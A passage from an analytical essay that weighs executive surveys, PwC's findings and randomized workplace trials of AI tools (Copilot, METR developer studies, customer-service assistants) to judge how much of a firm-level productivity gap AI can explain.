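Humlum and Vestergaard also tested whether AI use explains the decline in jobs for young workers. Denmark has had a decline like the American one in several exposed occupations. In the occupations they studied, the share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. They calculate that employers who encouraged chatbot use could account for at most 0.14 points of this fall. Employers might still be hiring less because they expect AI to do the work later, which a comparison of current users and non-users would miss.

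These records end in December 2024. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the study is better evidence about the first two years of chatbots than about what companies can do with AI today.

### What executives report

Company accounts can show that revenue rose but not why. An executive can say whether AI had anything to do with it, but the answer is only an opinion.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report the best survey of this kind. They questioned executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, using regular business surveys run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University. The American and British surveys recruit participants by telephone, verify their jobs and don't pay them. This matters because in paid online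 surveys of groups like senior executives, as many as 80% of respondents can be impostors.

The researchers asked executives how AI had affected employment and productivity at their own companies over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. They defined productivity as sales per employee, which is essentially PwC's measure. The past three years also closely match 2022–2025, when PwC's gap widened most.

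| | Effect over the past three years | Average effect expected over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 89% report none | +1.4% |
| Employment | More than 90% report none | −0.7% |

So at most 11% of companies had noticed any effect on productivity, good or bad. Over roughly the same period, sales per employee in PwC's exposed group rose about 5% relative to the least exposed group. If 11% of the exposed companies produced that whole gain and were of average size, AI would have had to raise their sales per employee by about 45%. The share of companies that benefited is probably higher in the exposed sectors than elsewhere, but even if it were 30%, those companies would have needed an average gain of about 17%.

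About 69% of the companies used AI, most often to generate text. But that figure counts any use, and the executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Adoption figures also depend heavily on the question and the sample. Yotzov and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025 and a McKinsey survey that put the share of organisations at 88%.

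Executives could also be missing real gains. If an architect finishes drawings half an hour early and uses the time to improve them, the client may be happier, but sales per employee won't change that year. If AI helps a company keep up with its competitors, its sales may be flat when they would otherwise have fallen. To report AI's effect correctly, an executive would have to guess how far sales would have fallen without it.

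The expected gains are larger but still fairly small. An increase of 1.4% over three years is a little under 0.5% a year. American executives were more optimistic, expecting 2.25% over the same period. Executives also expected AI to raise output by 0.8%, so about half of the productivity gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. This doesn't fit well with PwC's view of AI as a "job expander". American employees in the survey were closer to PwC's view, expecting AI to increase employment at their companies by 0.5%.

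These forecasts could easily be wrong. Yotzov and colleagues point out that AI is changing too fast to extrapolate from the recent past, and that the survey can't include companies that don't exist yet, which may create jobs. But if PwC is right that AI caused the gap, exposed companies' lead was already more than three times as large as the gain the average executive expects over the next three years.

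### Whether PwC's survey of chief executives fits its result

In PwC's own survey, only 8% of chief executives credited AI with more than a slight increase in revenue in the past year. The Barometer doesn't give the exact question or how many people answered it.

PwC argues that this "fits" the superstar result because most companies are still experimenting with AI, while a few have worked out how to make money from it. The proportions are also similar, as superstars make up a fifth of the most exposed quarter of companies, or 5% of PwC's whole sample.

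The similarity doesn't mean much, though, because PwC decided in advance that the superstars would be a fifth of the exposed group. If it had chosen the top tenth, they would be 2.5% of the sample. The two groups also met very different standards. The superstars more than doubled their revenue per employee over seven years, on average, whether or not AI was the cause, while chief executives in the 8% only had to believe that AI had raised revenue more than slightly in one year. PwC hasn't shown that any company belongs to both groups.

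PwC's other claims make the 8% harder to explain. PwC argues that AI is helping exposed companies grow and hire, so the effect should appear in their total revenue as well as their revenue per employee. If PwC's figures are pooled totals, total revenue grew about 8.3% in 2025 at the most exposed companies and 1.0% at the least exposed, a relative gain of about 7%. If 8% of the exposed companies produced that entire gain through AI, and they were average-sized, their revenue would have had to rise by about 90% in a year. Late accounts make the 2025 figures unreliable, but even with the 2024 gain of about 5%, their revenue would have had to rise by more than 60%.

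PwC could make two good replies. The first is that small gains add up. If AI had raised revenue by 2% at half of the exposed companies, that would account for one of the seven points. The stronger reply is that the survey counts each chief executive equally, while companies with more revenue have more weight in a pooled total. If the 8% ran companies with 40% of the exposed group's revenue, a gain of about 18% at those companies would account for all seven points. That is a large gain, but a few technology giants selling AI might have achieved it.

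The simpler explanation is that AI has had a small effect at most companies and a large one at a few, while much of the gap between sectors comes from other things, such as commodity prices, interest rates and acquisitions. This explanation also fits the 8%, and it fits Yotzov and colleagues' results better because it doesn't require executives to have overlooked a large increase in their own sales. It would also explain why the European study found a gain from AI use too small to account for PwC's gap.

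PwC could test its interpretation by linking the chief executives' answers to their companies' accounts. Researchers working with the Bank of England's survey have already linked its answers to accounts from Bureau van Dijk, which produces Orbis. PwC could then check whether the 8% are mostly in exposed sectors and whether their revenue per employee has grown faster than that of direct competitors. It should also check whether they were already growing faster before 2022. If they were, successful companies may simply have been more likely to buy AI.

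## What controlled experiments with workers show

Random assignment avoids the problem that successful companies may be more likely to buy AI. Suppose an insurer randomly chooses 100 of its 200 claims handlers to receive an AI assistant. The two groups will have roughly the same mix of fast and slow workers, and a rise in premiums or interest rates will affect both. If the handlers with the assistant then settle 10% more claims an hour, and the groups are large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, the assistant caused the difference.

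But a trial usually covers only one tool and one kind of work for less than a year. By the time researchers publish the results, the tool is often out of date.

### Software developers

Researchers have studied programmers more than most workers, partly because programming leaves a detailed record. In an early lab experiment, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster, though few programmers spend much of their time writing basic web servers from scratch.

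Trials in real workplaces have found smaller effects. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between September 2022 and December 2023, the companies randomly chose which developers first got Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as people typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). The estimate is imprecise because developers' output varies a lot from week to week, and the true effect could easily be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

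The 26% also applies only to developers who used Copilot. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and 42.5% had signed up after two reminders. If 42.5% of a company's developers produce 26% more, its developers' total output rises by about 11%.

Pull requests are an awkward measure of output, since a developer can split the same work into more of them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking developers to list their tasks in advance. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task and compared how long the tasks took. The 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI,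 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced the time by 20%. This is a good reason to be wary of studies that rely on workers' own estimates of time saved.

The slowdown may not apply to many other workers. These developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had very high standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Some of the lost time could be the early dip of a J-curve.

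Becker and colleagues work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR ran a second trial from August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Neither result rules out zero effect. A separate analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

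METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Microsoft had a similar problem with its Copilot trial, which it ended early because developers in the control group wanted the tool too.

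In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

The best evidence on newer tools comes from an observational study rather than a randomised trial. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as Claude Code and Copilot CLI spread through the company. Both are AI programming agents, which do far more than suggest the next line of code. The researchers estimate that engineers who adopted them completed about 24% more pull requests than they would have with only the older Copilot tools, which everyone already had. But the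 engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who were already producing more code were more likely to try Copilot CLI, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers allowed for such differences.

### Customer service and office work

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI at work, used data on 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company, but it was not a randomised trial. The company introduced an AI assistant, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, that suggested replies to customers' technical questions. The assistant was built on a version of GPT that predates ChatGPT. It raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains for new and less skilled agents.

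Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in an agent's performance after getting it with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. The rollout wasn't randomised, because managers decided who got the assistant first. If they had started with the agents who were improving fastest anyway, the estimate would credit the assistant with some of that improvement. As a check, the researchers replaced each agent's own start date with the date when the agent's team began getting access. The estimated gain was larger, so favouritism within teams probably doesn't explain the result.

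*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Alibaba in which a similar assistant produced a much smaller gain in speed. In January and February 2024, Alibaba gave about half of 5,940 fairly new customer-service agents an assistant built on its Qwen models. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access identified problems 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter.

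The difference arises mostly because identifying the problem takes only about 36 seconds of an average 466-second chat, so doing it 7.9% faster saves less than three seconds. Chats were about five seconds shorter overall, so agents must also have saved a little time later on. They used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that using them every time would shorten chats by 4.1%.

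Customers gave slightly higher ratings on average but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the agents with the best ratings before the trial, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These agents handled several chats at once and spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant.

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a trial at Procter & Gamble, measured quality rather than speed. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals each spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Judges who didn't know who had used AI scored the proposals. People working alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than people working alone without it, enough to move a proposal from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard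 deviations higher than people working alone without it, so one person with AI did at least as well as two people without.

If a company would otherwise assign two people to a task like this, AI could halve the labour. But the proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, which may have impressed the judges, and the trial doesn't show whether any of the ideas made money.

The broadest trial, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), followed 7,137 people doing ordinary office work at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, documents and video meetings. On average, they spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, down from 11.7. People who used Copilot in at least half the weeks saved 3.6 hours. Time in meetings didn't change. The number of documents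 completed rose by about 4%, but the data are consistent with anything from a 2% fall to a 10% rise.

Microsoft sells Copilot, and its employees helped write all four Copilot studies described here. That is a reason for some caution, although several of the results would not help Microsoft sell the product.

### From tasks to the whole company

A large gain on a task can be a small gain for a company, because employees spend most of their time on other things. Suppose AI can help with 20% of working time, employees use it for half of that time, and using it cuts the time a task takes by 25%. The company saves 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 2.5% of its labour. Employees can then do the same work in 97.5% of the time. If they use the remaining time just as productively, output per worker rises by 1/0.975 − 1, or about 2.6%.

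In general, the gain is

$$g=\frac{1}{1-s\,u\,t}-1$$

where $s$ is the share of working time AI can help with, $u$ is the share of that time for which people use it, and $t$ is the share of time it saves when they do. Varying the three numbers shows what it would take to produce a lead like the 7.7% PwC found:

| Time AI can help with | Share of that time people use it | Time saved when they do | Total labour saved | Rise in output per worker |
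|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 100% | 25% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 56% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| 57% | 50% | 25% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| 40% | 75% | 25% | 7.5% | 8.1% |

The third row uses the time saving from the web-server experiment, the largest in any of these studies, but the result is still below 7.7%. Companies would have to use AI much more widely to reach that figure, as in the last two rows. The calculation also assumes that the least exposed companies gain nothing from AI. If AI saved them 1% of their labour, the most exposed companies would have to save 8.1% to be 7.7% ahead.

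Generative AI can't have caused much of the lead that existed by 2022, though. Since then, the most exposed group has gained about 5% on the least exposed, which would take a labour saving of 4.8% to produce. By 2024, the last year with reasonably complete accounts, the gain was only 2.1%, and the modest assumptions in the first row are enough to account for it.

The trials suggest similar amounts. Workers with Copilot saved 1.3 hours a week on email, which is 3.2% of a 40-hour week and enough to raise output by 3.3% if they used all of it productively. At a hypothetical software company, developers are 40% of the staff, and half of them use coding agents and produce 24% more, as at Microsoft. This is equivalent to saving 19% of those developers' time, or 3.9% of the company's labour, and would raise output per worker by about 4%.

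### Why a company may gain less

The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* points out that work often has to pass through several people, and the slowest step limits total output. If an architecture practice can draw ten houses a month but its only senior partner can check six, AI that doubles the number of drawings won't help it finish more designs.

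Meetings may be a bottleneck of this kind. Workers in the Microsoft 365 trial could change how they handled email on their own, but they couldn't shorten a meeting without their colleagues' agreement. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Dillon and colleagues found no clear change in meetings even among people with more such colleagues. But on average only 37% of those people's close colleagues had Copilot, so the trial can't show what would happen if a whole company adopted it.

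Checking and correcting AI's work also takes time. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a study in which software projects that adopted Cursor produced code faster in the first two months, but the code became more complex over time and triggered more warnings from automatic checks. Somebody may have to fix those problems later. If checking and repairs used up 10 of the 25 percentage points of time saved in the first row of the table, the company's total saving would fall from 2.5% to 1.5%.

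Some of the time saved benefits the employee rather than the employer. In the Microsoft 365 trial, nearly a quarter of the reduction in email time came outside normal working hours. Answering less email at night makes an employee better off but leaves the company's revenue per employee unchanged.

PwC's measure does not include the cost of AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a *Fortune* estimate that the heaviest AI user at Meta could have cost the company more than $1.4 million in 30 days.

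### Why a company may gain more

The table assumes that a company does the same work as before, only faster. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) provides experimental evidence that a company could gain more by reorganising the work. All 515 young, fast-growing companies in the experiment received AI tools and technical training. A randomly chosen group also learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business topics. The companies that learned about reorganising found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and had 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest, although their demand for labour was no higher.

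This trial supports PwC's advice to redesign work around AI better than PwC's own survey does, because the companies that got the information were chosen at random. But the 1.9 figure is weak evidence about the companies in PwC's sample, which have revenue of at least $50 million. The programme lasted ten weeks, and one of its success stories is a startup that went from no revenue to $40,000. Doubling revenue is far easier at that size. The largest gains were also in the top tenth of companies, so the typical startup probably gained much less than the average. Both groups had AI, so the trial measures only the value of knowing where to use it.

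Companies can also sell products that depend on AI. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied startups' product descriptions and job ads and concluded that building AI into the product is one of the main ways they grow without hiring large teams of knowledge workers. The startups weren't randomly assigned to do this, so those that did may differ in other ways. But the idea is plausible, and calculations based on saved time leave out this kind of growth. For example, an architecture practice that sells software for homeowners to design their own extensions can double its revenue even if its architects draw no faster.
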